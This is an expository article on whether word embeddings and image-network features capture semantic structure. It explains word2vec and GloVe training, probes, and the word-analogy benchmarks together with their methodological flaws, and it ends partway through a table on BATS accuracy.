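# How far word embeddings and image-network features capture semantic structure

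## What a learned space is and what it is said to capture

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers, typically a few hundred per word, from a large body of text, and nobody decides beforehand what any one of them should mean. Similarly, neural networks that classify photographs turn each picture into thousands of intermediate numbers before producing an answer such as "dog". In both cases the numbers can serve as coordinates, so that a word or an image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Since 2013 researchers have reported that the geometry of these spaces reflects meaning. Words with related meanings lie near each other, the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman", and some coordinates in image networks rise when a lamp is in the picture. How well these reports hold up depends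 a good deal on their exact claims.

### How a program learns word vectors

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, which the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954. It holds that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their distributions, where a word's distribution is the set of surroundings in which it occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, apart from odd ones that explain one word by the other. "Lawyer" shares only some of those surroundings, and few speakers would use it to fill the gap in "I've had my eyes examined by the same ... for twenty years". Harris was more careful about the hypothesis than some of his successors. He denied that language has the same structure in form as in meaning, and he noted in a footnote that Y. Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to him, did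 not think anyone could establish such a correspondence.

Word2vec, a program from Google, turned the hypothesis into a fast training procedure. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) described its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling. The program starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour of another word. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) offers a reason for using two vectors. "Dog" hardly ever occurs next to "dog", so the program ought to give that pair a low score, but with only one vector per word the score would be a sum of squares, which cannot fall below zero.

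The program then moves through the text word by word. It pairs each centre word with every neighbour within a window, for instance up to five words on either side, and scores each pair with a dot product, multiplying the matching numbers in the two words' vectors and adding up the results. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the score into a probability that the pair came from the text. A score of zero gives 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0. Training adjusts the two vectors to raise this probability. The adjustment is proportional to the gap between the probability and 1, so the vectors move far more for a pair at 0.5 than for a pair at 0.99.

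With true pairs alone this would go wrong. Goldberg and Levy point out that the program could make all the vectors identical and long. Once every dot product reaches about 40, every pair has a probability of practically 1, and the vectors no longer distinguish anything. So for each true neighbour the program also draws a few random words, treats them as false neighbours, and pushes the centre word away from them. For a centre word w, a true neighbour c and random words n₁ to nₖ, training maximises

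log σ(v_w · u_c) + log σ(−v_w · u_n₁) + … + log σ(−v_w · u_nₖ)

where v is a word's vector as centre and u its vector as neighbour. The random words also save a great deal of computing, because the original form of skip-gram compared the true neighbour with the entire vocabulary, which can run to millions of words, at every step. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small training sets and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew them according to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which in their trials beat both plain frequency and an equal chance for every word. Under that rule a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often.

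Training pulls the vectors for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" towards the neighbour vectors of words like "eyes" and "examined", so the two end up pointing in much the same direction, even though nothing in this procedure pulls them directly together and the words seldom appear side by side. This is the usual explanation of why the method works. Goldberg and Levy give it themselves but call it "very hand-wavy", and when they asked in 2014 why the procedure produces good word vectors, they answered, "We don't really know."

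*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts instead from a table of how often each word occurs near every other word in the whole text. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of their count, with less weight on rare pairs.

Researchers mostly compare two learned vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the dot product and the cosine are both zero, so the vectors are perpendicular. Doubling (3, 4) to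 (6, 8) would change neither cosine, because the measure ignores length.

### Layers, units and directions in an image network

A convolutional image network takes in a picture as a grid of pixels, with three colour values for each, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The network lays each filter over every patch of the grid, multiplies the values in the patch by the weights, adds the products, and typically replaces a negative result with zero. Each filter therefore produces one map, with high numbers wherever the patch matched the weights. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps, and the next layer takes in all of them, so its filters combine the results of earlier ones over a wider area of the picture. During training, the network classifies labelled photographs, and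 a program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

A unit is one coordinate of a layer. In an image network, a unit is one channel, meaning one filter and the map it produces. In a layer with 256 channels, the 256 numbers at a given position in the picture form a vector, and averaging each map gives a single vector for the whole picture. A direction is any weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40. Unit 12 alone is also a direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on the other 255 units.

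Word2vec's training objective depends on the word vectors only through their dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. A meaning captured by one coordinate could therefore just as well be spread across all of them, so the objective gives no reason to expect a single axis to be meaningful. A convolutional network replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately, and that operation does depend on the choice of axes. This is one reason why claims about single units have mostly concerned image networks.

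### Four claims about such spaces

Writers on these spaces often run four claims together, although different observations would count against each.

The most modest claim is that similar things lie close together. Evidence against it would include nearest neighbours that strike people as unrelated, or human similarity ratings that do not follow the cosines. Mikolov and colleagues printed a few awkward neighbours when they compared two of their models on infrequent phrases. The closest entry to the astronaut Alan Bean was "moonwalker" in one model and "Rebbeca Naomi" in the other, which used negative sampling. A few misses among rare phrases do little to weaken a claim about a general tendency. A harder problem is deciding what "similar" should mean. The nearest entry to "chess master" was "chess grandmaster" in one model and "Garry Kasparov" in the other, and only the first is the same kind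 of thing as a chess master. The kind of similarity also depends on the training settings. Word2vec discards many occurrences of frequent words before it forms its windows, so the windows reach further across the text, which Goldberg and Levy say makes the resulting similarities more topical. Someone who wants synonyms and someone who wants words on the same subject could therefore disagree about whether the same list of neighbours is a good one.

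A stronger claim is that pairs of words in the same relation differ by the same offset, where an offset is the difference between two words' vectors. If so, one can do arithmetic with meanings. Mikolov and colleagues reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Pennington and colleagues wrote the idea as an equation between differences, but no one expects learned vectors to satisfy it exactly, so the claim is one of degree and needs a baseline. Suppose that all countries lie in one cluster and all capitals in another, with the capitals scattered in no matching order. Every offset then points roughly from one cluster to the other, even if France is paired with Madrid and Spain with Paris. Finding that shuffled pairs do as well as the true ones would therefore count against parallel offsets. This can happen even when similar words are close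 together, as they are in these clusters.

The claim about single units is that one unit responds to one concept that people recognise, such as lamps. This claim fails if the unit also responds strongly to other things, or if many lamps leave it at zero. A gallery of the ten pictures with the highest activations can hide both faults, because it omits the pictures in the middle of the range and the lamps that did not activate the unit. Units also need to be compared with arbitrary directions in the same layer, because if those directions match human concepts as often as the units do, the units have no special status.

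The last claim is that a concept corresponds to some direction, which need not be a single axis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. One good counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey lists several. For example, researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is much harder to refute, because showing that one concept isn't a direction in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only once its author specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the data.

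A failed search for a direction may mean only that the researcher has defined the concept differently from the network. A 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues illustrates this with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When they used a simple linear classifier to read the colour of each piece from the network's activations, it was right only 62–75% of the time. When they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy at the network's fourth layer was 99%.

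If male and female words differ by a shared offset, that offset is a direction, but a direction need not come from pairs. Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The bridge has no obvious opposite, so, as Lee and colleagues note, a definition built on pairs of opposites does not extend naturally to such a case.

### Present, simply arranged, used

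All four claims are about how a space is laid out. They are stronger than the claim that the space contains the information, but they could be true even if the network doesn't use the layout.

Information is present in a space if some procedure, however complicated, can recover it from the vectors. By this weak standard, the raw pixels of a photograph contain the information that there is a dog in it, since a person can tell by looking, though no one would expect a weighted sum of pixel values to show it. Information is simply arranged if an easy geometric operation can recover it, such as taking a cosine, adding a fixed offset, or applying a threshold along one direction. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network changes the output as expected.

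The standard tool for testing the first two is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A flexible probe tests whether the property is present, and a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, tests whether it is arranged simply. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives reasons for caution about both. Probes can recover a fair amount even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy of 87.8%, to use his example, means little without a random network's accuracy for comparison. Probes can also memorise, which Hewitt and Liang tested in 2019 by giving words random labels that a probe could get right only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real task than on the random one, while for more flexible probes the gap tended to be small. *Understanding AI from the Inside*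 (2026), a review of methods for studying the workings of networks, notes that low accuracy is not conclusive either, since the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it.

A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its hidden values. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. The network computes three hidden values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, and outputs the second. A probe reads i + j from the first hidden value without error, so a researcher might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. That conclusion would be wrong, because overwriting the first hidden value with any other number would not change the output.

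Larger networks show the same gap. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudokus, mazes and other puzzles. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzle from its activations, but removing the directions the probes found disturbed the network about as much as the random controls did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers split a model's activations into features and compared those a probe relied on with those that drove the model's behaviour. Some features did both, and removing them flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Belinkov also cites 2021 work by Lovering and colleagues, in which models relied more on properties that were easier to extract. Ease of extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property. *Open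 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the network.

During training, word2vec uses its vectors only to score neighbouring words by dot product. It never subtracts one word vector from another. If the offset from "Spain" to "Madrid" matches the one from "France" to "Paris", the match is a by-product that researchers discovered afterwards. Finding out whether a larger system that takes the vectors as input uses this match would require an experiment on that system.

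## The word-analogy test and its first results

Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig first reported matching offsets in 2013, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. Their vectors predated word2vec's and came from a recurrent network, a model that reads a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. They claimed that a relation such as singular to plural, or male to female, appears in these vectors as roughly the same offset for every pair of words with that relation. Psychologists had pictured human analogies in a similar way since the 1970s, with what they call the parallelogram model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig added a test that anyone could run on any set of word vectors.

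Each question in the test has the form a : a* :: b : b*, which reads "a is to a* as b is to b*". The program gets a, a* and b, for example "man", "woman" and "king", but not the relation, which here is gender. It has to find b* among all the words in its vocabulary.

Suppose each word's vector had only three coordinates, for being a person, being royal and being female. "Man" would be (1, 0, 0), "woman" (1, 0, 1), "king" (1, 1, 0) and "queen" (1, 1, 1). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0, 1), and adding it to "king" gives (1, 1, 1), which is exactly "queen". Learned vectors have hundreds of unlabeled coordinates, and the sum almost never equals a word's vector, so the test needs a rule for choosing among nearby words.

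### From an offset to an answer

The standard rule chooses the word x that maximises

cos(x, a* − a + b)

where the search leaves out the three question words, a restriction that turns out to matter a good deal. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this rule 3CosAdd and showed that one can write it in another way. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had scaled all their word vectors to length 1. With such vectors, the cosine above is the dot product of x with the sum, divided by the length of the sum. That length is the same for every candidate, so it can't change which one wins. What remains is a dot product of x with each question word, and between vectors of length 1 a dot product is simply a cosine. So 3CosAdd chooses the x that maximises

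cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

In the royal example, that is a word close to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". Levy and Goldberg found this version much less puzzling than the arithmetic. It also makes the result a little less impressive, because it involves no offset and a word could be chosen mainly for being very close to "king".

Another rule keeps nearer to the original claim. PairDirection, also Levy and Goldberg's name, chooses the x that maximises

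cos(x − b, a* − a)

This rule compares the direction of two offsets and ignores how far x lies from b. In the toy space, "queen" minus "king" is (0, 0, 1), the same as "woman" minus "man", so "queen" gets the highest possible score of 1 under this rule too.

### Four sets of questions

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote 8,000 questions, which later writers call the MSR set after Microsoft Research. All of them test grammar, covering the forms of adjectives (good : best :: smart : smartest), nouns (dog : dog's :: cat : cat's) and verbs (work : worked :: accept : accepted).

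The usual benchmark became the Google set, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It contains 19,544 questions on 14 relations. Five are semantic, such as country and currency (Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial) or male and female relatives (brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter), and nine are grammatical. The researchers listed word pairs by hand and then combined pairs from the same list into questions, so 68 American cities paired with their states gave about 2,500 questions. One city with a badly placed vector can therefore cause dozens of wrong answers. They counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly the expected word, so synonyms were marked wrong.

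In SemEval's *Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity* (2012), a task in a series of shared evaluations for language software, systems judge how well word pairs fit a relation they all more or less share, rather than finding a missing word. One of the task's 79 relations has king : crown and police : badge as model pairs. To score wife : ring, Levy and Goldberg rated it as an analogy with each model pair and averaged the ratings. They ranked several dozen pairs per relation by their averages.

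The Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, came out of dissatisfaction with the narrowness of the others. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, chose 40 relations and found 50 word pairs for each. Combining every pair with each of the other 49 gives 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all, although they print the total as 99,200. The relations fall into four types of ten:

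| Type | What the relation does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | changes a word's grammatical form | student : students, follow : followed |
| Derivational | makes a new word from an old one | life : lifeless, create : recreate |
| Lexicographic | links words as a thesaurus does | sofa : couch, car : engine, clean : dirty |
| Encyclopedic | states a fact about the world | Athens : Greece, fox : den, blood : red |

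BATS is fairer than the Google set in some respects. It accepts more than one answer when several are right, such as "mammal" and "canine" for the class a dog belongs to. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues also left out words that a dictionary lists under more than one part of speech. The Google set includes pairs like walk : walks, where either word could be a noun or a verb.

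### The first scores

On the MSR set, the largest recurrent-network vectors got 39.6% of the questions right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of which words occur in which documents, got between 11% and 17%. These scores are low, but they are far above chance, since the program chose each answer from tens of thousands of words.

Mikolov and colleagues at Google compared several models trained on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per word. The recurrent network's vectors solved 36% of the grammatical questions in the Google set but only 9% of the semantic ones, even though this kind of vector had produced the famous "queen" example. Skip-gram, the version of word2vec described earlier, solved 59% of the grammatical questions and 55% of the semantic ones, so most of its advantage was on the semantic questions.

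Scores on the Google set then rose quickly. Skip-gram, trained on six billion words of news text with 1,000 numbers per word, got 65.6% of all questions right. In 2014, Pennington and colleagues reported 75.0% for GloVe, trained on 42 billion words of web text.

The exact-match score doesn't show that some wrong answers are more sensible than others. In a table of examples from Mikolov and colleagues, the pair big : bigger led correctly from "cold" to "colder" but also from "small" to "larger". Given Einstein : scientist, the vectors produced "violinist" for Mozart and "midfielder" for the footballer Messi. Copper : Cu gave the right symbols for zinc and gold, but "plutonium" for uranium. About 60% of the table would count as correct under the exact-match rule. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage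 points, as one would expect if a single pair's offset contains the relation plus a fair amount that is peculiar to the two words.

The overall score also depends on which questions the test contains. Gladkova and colleagues point out that two of the five semantic relations in the Google set are really the same one, country and capital, and that together they supply about 57% of the semantic questions. Pennington and colleagues got higher semantic scores with vectors trained on Wikipedia than with vectors trained on a larger collection of news. They thought this was probably because Wikipedia has thorough articles on most of the cities and countries in the test. A high semantic score therefore partly reflects how well the training text covers geography.

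Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe with its original settings on about five billion words. The vectors got 80.4% on the Google set, better than in the original study, but only 28.5% on BATS. Accuracy on BATS was still fairly high for inflections, but it reached 20% on only three of the ten derivational relations. It was also low on the thesaurus-like relations, although BATS counts more answers as correct. Their second model, built from compressed word counts, averaged 22.1%. It solved 77% of the questions on capitals and 71% of those on regular plurals, but 16% of those on exact synonyms and none of those on animals and their shelters. It got 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation that made the test famous.

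Rare words may explain some of the low scores, since several of the derivational relations contain them and a program has less text to learn them from. Gladkova and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because other derivational relations did poorly even though their words were about as common as those in an easier relation. The rule may also lower scores. When their count-based model had to complete cherry : red :: potato : ?, it typically made mistakes such as "potatoes". The rule excludes question words such as "potato", and the plural was presumably the next closest word. Such a mistake shows only that adding the offset didn't produce "brown", and the vectors may still contain the information that potatoes are brown.

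### Count vectors solve analogies too

In the first reports it looked as though a neural network had discovered these relations. Levy and Goldberg tested this by leaving the network out. They took 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and gave each word a vector with one coordinate for every context in which it might occur, where a context is a neighbouring word together with its position, up to two places to either side. In "the old king of France", the contexts of "king" are "the" two places before, "old" one before, "of" one after and "France" two after. The value of each coordinate is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word w and the context c:

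PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

If a word and a context occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 0. If they occur together eight times as often, their PMI is log 8. Levy and Goldberg replaced negative values with zero. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words, each word has roughly 758,000 coordinates, nearly all of them zero. Half the words have 415 or fewer nonzero coordinates.

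These coordinates have readable labels, unlike those of an embedding. The three strongest contexts of "king" are parts of monarchs' names: Tut, Jeongjo and Adulyadej. To see what "woman" and "queen" share, Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two words' vectors coordinate by coordinate. The names of historical queens ranked near the top. Sorting the shared contexts by frequency brought up "she", "her" and a long list of women's first names. The counts therefore contain something like the "female" axis of the toy example, but it is spread over a great many contexts.

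With 3CosAdd, the count vectors solved 45% of the Google questions, compared with 63% for word2vec vectors trained on the same text. Levy and Goldberg traced much of the gap to the 3CosAdd rule. For example, the answer to London : England :: Baghdad : ? should be "Iraq". In the count vectors, the cosines of "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, with "England", "London" and "Baghdad" are 0.031, 0.031 and 0.244, which 3CosAdd combines into 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244. For "Iraq" they are 0.049, 0.038 and 0.206, which gives 0.217, so 3CosAdd picks "Mosul". "Iraq" is over one and a half times as similar to "England" as "Mosul" is, which suggests that the answer should be a country. But both of those similarities are so small that the similarity to "Baghdad" outweighs them.

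Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts. It chooses the x that maximises

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Cosines between embeddings can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first shift them to a scale from 0 to 1. Under this rule, increasing a similarity by 50% raises the score by 50%, however small the similarity was. "Iraq" now scores 0.259 and "Mosul" 0.236.

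The percentages of correct answers for all three rules were as follows:

| Rule | Vectors | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | word2vec | 53.98 | 62.70 | 38.49 |
| 3CosAdd | counts | 29.04 | 45.05 | 38.54 |
| 3CosMul | word2vec | 59.09 | 66.72 | 38.67 |
| 3CosMul | counts | 56.83 | 68.24 | 38.37 |
| PairDirection | word2vec | 9.26 | 14.51 | 44.77 |
| PairDirection | counts | 0.66 | 0.75 | 45.19 |

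With 3CosMul, the count vectors come within a few points of word2vec on the MSR set and slightly ahead of it on the Google set. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network preserves patterns already in the counts rather than discovering the relations itself, which fits the later account of word2vec as a way of compressing a table of such counts. The conclusion seems broadly right, though the scores depend on the scoring rule and on how the counts are weighted and compressed. Pennington and colleagues found that 3CosMul did worse than the ordinary rule in almost all of their experiments. They also reported that PMI-like weightings did very poorly on analogies in their compressed count vectors, whereas Levy and Goldberg left theirs uncompressed.

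The two kinds of vector also succeed on somewhat different questions. Over the MSR and Google sets together, both were right on 54% of the questions, both were wrong on 24%, and only one was right on about 23%. The count vectors were better at geography, and word2vec was better at most verb forms. For both, scores varied far more between relations than between the two kinds of vector, so an average of 67% is close to the score on very few relations. Under 3CosMul, word2vec got 91% of the questions on the capitals of well-known countries, 86% of those on comparatives, 24% of those that turn adjectives into adverbs and 15% of those on currencies. The count vectors ranged from 99% on the same capitals to 11% on currencies.

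The same wrong word was often the answer to many questions of the same type. Word2vec wrongly gave "Fresno" 82 times in questions about cities and states, and the count vectors wrongly gave "daughter" 47 times in questions about family members. Levy and Goldberg counted a mistake as a default if the same wrong word appeared at least ten times within a relation. Defaults made up 39% of word2vec's errors and 49% of the count vectors' errors. In the verb questions, the right verb in the wrong form was more than ten times as common as the wrong verb in the right form, so the vectors were much better at staying close to b than at applying the relation.

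### When only the direction counts

PairDirection measures only whether offsets are parallel, so it should do well if those in a relation are. With word2vec vectors, it scored 14.5% on the Google set and 9.3% on the MSR set, while 3CosAdd scored 62.7% and 54.0%.

Levy and Goldberg gave early evidence that a large part of 3CosAdd's success depended on the answer being close to the question words. When they compared offsets without requiring this closeness, more than three quarters of the correct answers on the Google set disappeared. A score of 60% or 75% therefore could not by itself show that offsets are parallel, although people had taken a correct answer under 3CosAdd as a sign that two offsets match.

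It doesn't show that they aren't parallel, either. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that a search through the whole vocabulary turns up words that differ from "king" in the right direction but are otherwise unrelated to it, such as feminine words that aren't royal. This can happen in the toy space if "queen" is slightly out of place, at (1, 0.8, 1), and a very feminine, non-royal word lies at (1, 0, 6). The offset from "king" to "queen" is then (0, −0.2, 1), whose cosine with (0, 0, 1) is 0.981. The offset to the other word is (0, −1, 6), with a cosine of 0.986, so PairDirection ranks it higher. 3CosAdd compares both words with (1, 1, 1) and gives "queen" 0.995 and the other word 0.66. Scaling all vectors to length 1 rules out a case this lopsided, but the problem remains because related words tend to be close together. The offset between them is short, and a small error turns a short offset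 much further than a long one. Among almost 190,000 candidates, the offset to some distant word may well point in a better direction than the offset to the right answer.

The SemEval results support this explanation. People had already chosen the candidate pairs as related, so distant, unrelated words can't be selected, and PairDirection beat 3CosAdd by about six points. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used PairDirection for SemEval and 3CosAdd for their grammatical questions, but their paper didn't mention the switch. Levy and Goldberg worked it out from their own trials and confirmed it by writing to them. The contrast was sharpest with count vectors, for which PairDirection solved fewer than 1% of the Google questions but scored 45.19% on SemEval, the best result Levy and Goldberg obtained on that set.

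## What else produces a correct analogy answer

3CosAdd can give the right answer even when two offsets point in quite different directions. Suppose five words have these vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| debug | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| debugging | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) |
| scream | (1, 0, 0) |
| screaming | (0.9, 0.4, 0) |
| table | (0.2, 0, 1) |

The question is debug : debugging :: scream : ?, and the expected answer is "screaming". The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is (0, −0.1, 0.3), and adding it to "scream" gives (1, −0.1, 0.3). The cosine of the result is 0.95 with "scream", 0.83 with "screaming", 0.66 with "debug", 0.65 with "debugging" and 0.47 with "table". The test forbids the three question words, so 3CosAdd picks "screaming", which counts as correct. But the offset from "scream" to "screaming" is (−0.1, 0.4, 0), and its cosine with the first offset is about −0.3. 3CosAdd picked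 "screaming" because it is close to "scream" and the only other word allowed was "table".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, described this possibility and measured how much it matters. He ran the Google analogy questions on three sets of word2vec vectors trained on the same web and Wikipedia text, differing only in window size.

### Letting the question words compete

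When Linzen forbade nothing, the word nearest to a* − a + b was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. It was never a. The version of 3CosAdd that adds and subtracts cosines helps to explain this pattern. A word's cosine with itself is 1, so for vectors of length 1 the question words get these scores:

- b scores 1 − cos(a, b) + cos(a*, b)
- a* scores 1 − cos(a, a*) + cos(a*, b)
- a scores cos(a, b) + cos(a, a*) − 1

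Both b and a* gain a full point for their similarity to themselves, while a loses one. Of the two, b scores higher whenever a is closer to a* than to b. This is normally true when a is "debug", which has more in common with "debugging" than with "scream". It is less certain for Athens : Greece :: Baghdad : ?, since two capitals can be more alike than a capital and its country.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, repeated the experiment with the GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues had released. These are the percentages of correct answers on the Google set:

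| Numbers per word | Question words forbidden | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24 | 30.43 |
| 100 | 63.19 | 33.47 |
| 300 | 71.85 | 19.42 |

Without the usual rule, the longest vectors go from the best results to the worst, and their score on the MSR set falls from 61.64% to 11.85%. The SemEval scores don't change, because that task involves no search through the vocabulary. When the program wrongly answered with a question word, that word was b 99% of the time.

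BATS gives a similar result. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that GloVe's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0% when they allowed the question words as answers. For inflections, the easiest type, it fell from 59.5% to 10.5%. But when they counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the top three, overall accuracy fell only from 38.8% to 34.0%. In many of these questions the right word evidently ranked just behind a question word, so the arithmetic was not completely wrong.

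*Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) found the same weakness in sentence vectors. Its questions were built from whole sentences, for example by putting "Amman" and then "Jordan" into "I've never been to ...". Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words gave 82% correct answers when the input sentences were excluded as answers and 41% when they were allowed. BERT-Base, a language model that produces a different vector for a word in each context, got 65% and 15%. Zhu and de Melo suspect that a candidate is usually about as similar to a* as to a, so those two terms nearly cancel and the rule mostly measures similarity to b.

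The drop can be avoided. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023, without forbidding the question words as answers. On questions like Greece : Athens :: China : ?, they reported 47% accuracy with the raw vectors and 80% after transforming the vectors with weights from 80 of the model's attention heads. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and these 80 copy word meanings. However, the program chose only among the words in each task's own list, which is far easier than searching a full vocabulary. For some grammatical relations, the wrong answers were still often question words.

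### Would a person rule them out too?

Forbidding a program to answer with a word from the question makes it better at analogies, but it also makes the program's success weaker evidence about the geometry of the space. The rule may seem fair, since nobody who understood debug : debugging :: scream : ? would answer "scream", and Linzen agrees in a footnote that a person would probably exclude the question words.

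This answer seems right, because the defence justifies excluding the question words only when the goal is to solve analogies, and the original claim was about where the arithmetic lands. Testing whether "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" requires including "king" among the possible answers, and "king" is usually closer than "queen".

The rule against answering with a word from the question can also exclude the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the answer is "white" again. In their data, GloVe's accuracy generally rose with the similarity between a* and b*, the second words of the two pairs, but it dropped to 10% when the similarity was above 0.9. They attribute this drop to questions of this kind. The rule also affects well-known claims about gender bias, since a program given man : doctor :: woman : ? can't answer "doctor".

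Still, the rule removes only three words, and picking the right one from the remaining hundreds of thousands is not luck. The 93% figure alone doesn't show that the offset is useless. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) lists the tendency to return a question word among the method's known problems, and *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) treats this tendency as established. To find out how much the offset contributes once the question words are excluded, one has to compare 3CosAdd with rules that don't use it.

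### How far one gets without the offset

Linzen tried several such rules, none of which could return a word from the question. The simplest ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It solved 70% of the plural questions, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Another rule, which subtracts the offset instead of adding it, still solved 45%. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence of a common offset from singular to plural.

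Another rule ignores only a and returns the word nearest to a* + b. It did better than returning the nearest neighbour of b in ten of the 14 relations. In questions about capitals, for instance, a* indicates that the answer should be a country, and b indicates roughly which one.

Averaged over the whole Google set, the three rules solved the following percentages of questions:

| Window | 3CosAdd | Nearest to a* + b | Nearest to b |
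|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 |

3CosAdd beat these rules in every relation, though sometimes only narrowly, so the offset contributes something. The vectors with the two-word window rank last on 3CosAdd, the usual score, but gain the most over the simpler rules, which makes them the best evidence for consistent offsets. Linzen recommends that researchers report at least the nearest-neighbour score alongside the 3CosAdd score.

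He also asked every question backwards, for example debugging : debug :: screaming : ?. This reverses both offsets and leaves them as parallel as before, so a test that measured only parallelism would give the same score. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, with larger drops for the capitals of well-known countries (from 90% to 53%) and for American cities and states (from 69% to 17%). 3CosAdd tended to lose the most accuracy on the same relations as the nearest-neighbour rule (correlation 0.72).

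The fall for cities is partly understandable, because several cities lie in the same state. If the offsets from Sacramento and Fresno to California were identical, the two cities would have the same vector. No single offset can therefore fit the relation exactly. But each country has only one capital, and accuracy on capitals also fell by 37 points.

Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, made a broader comparison, using 152,251 questions pooled from the Google, MSR, SemEval and BATS sets. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the right word's rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. As a baseline, they ranked the vocabulary once by similarity to b and once by similarity to a*, and kept whichever ranking placed the right answer higher. Choosing between the rankings this way makes the baseline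 harder to beat, but no real program could do it because it requires knowing the answer.

3CosAdd's average gain over this baseline was 0.42 for named entities such as countries and capitals, 0.345 for inflections and 0.106 for derivations. The gain was practically zero for most other relations between word meanings, such as synonyms and parts of things. Adding the offset did clearly help with pairs that differ in gender, which include the famous "queen" example.

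### Near answers are easier

If the offset did most of the work, it should be able to reach a distant answer about as well as a close one. Rogers and colleagues checked this by sorting the BATS questions according to the cosine similarity between b and b*. These are the percentages that 3CosAdd solved in some of the bands:

| Similarity of b and b* | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
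| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5 | 83.5 |

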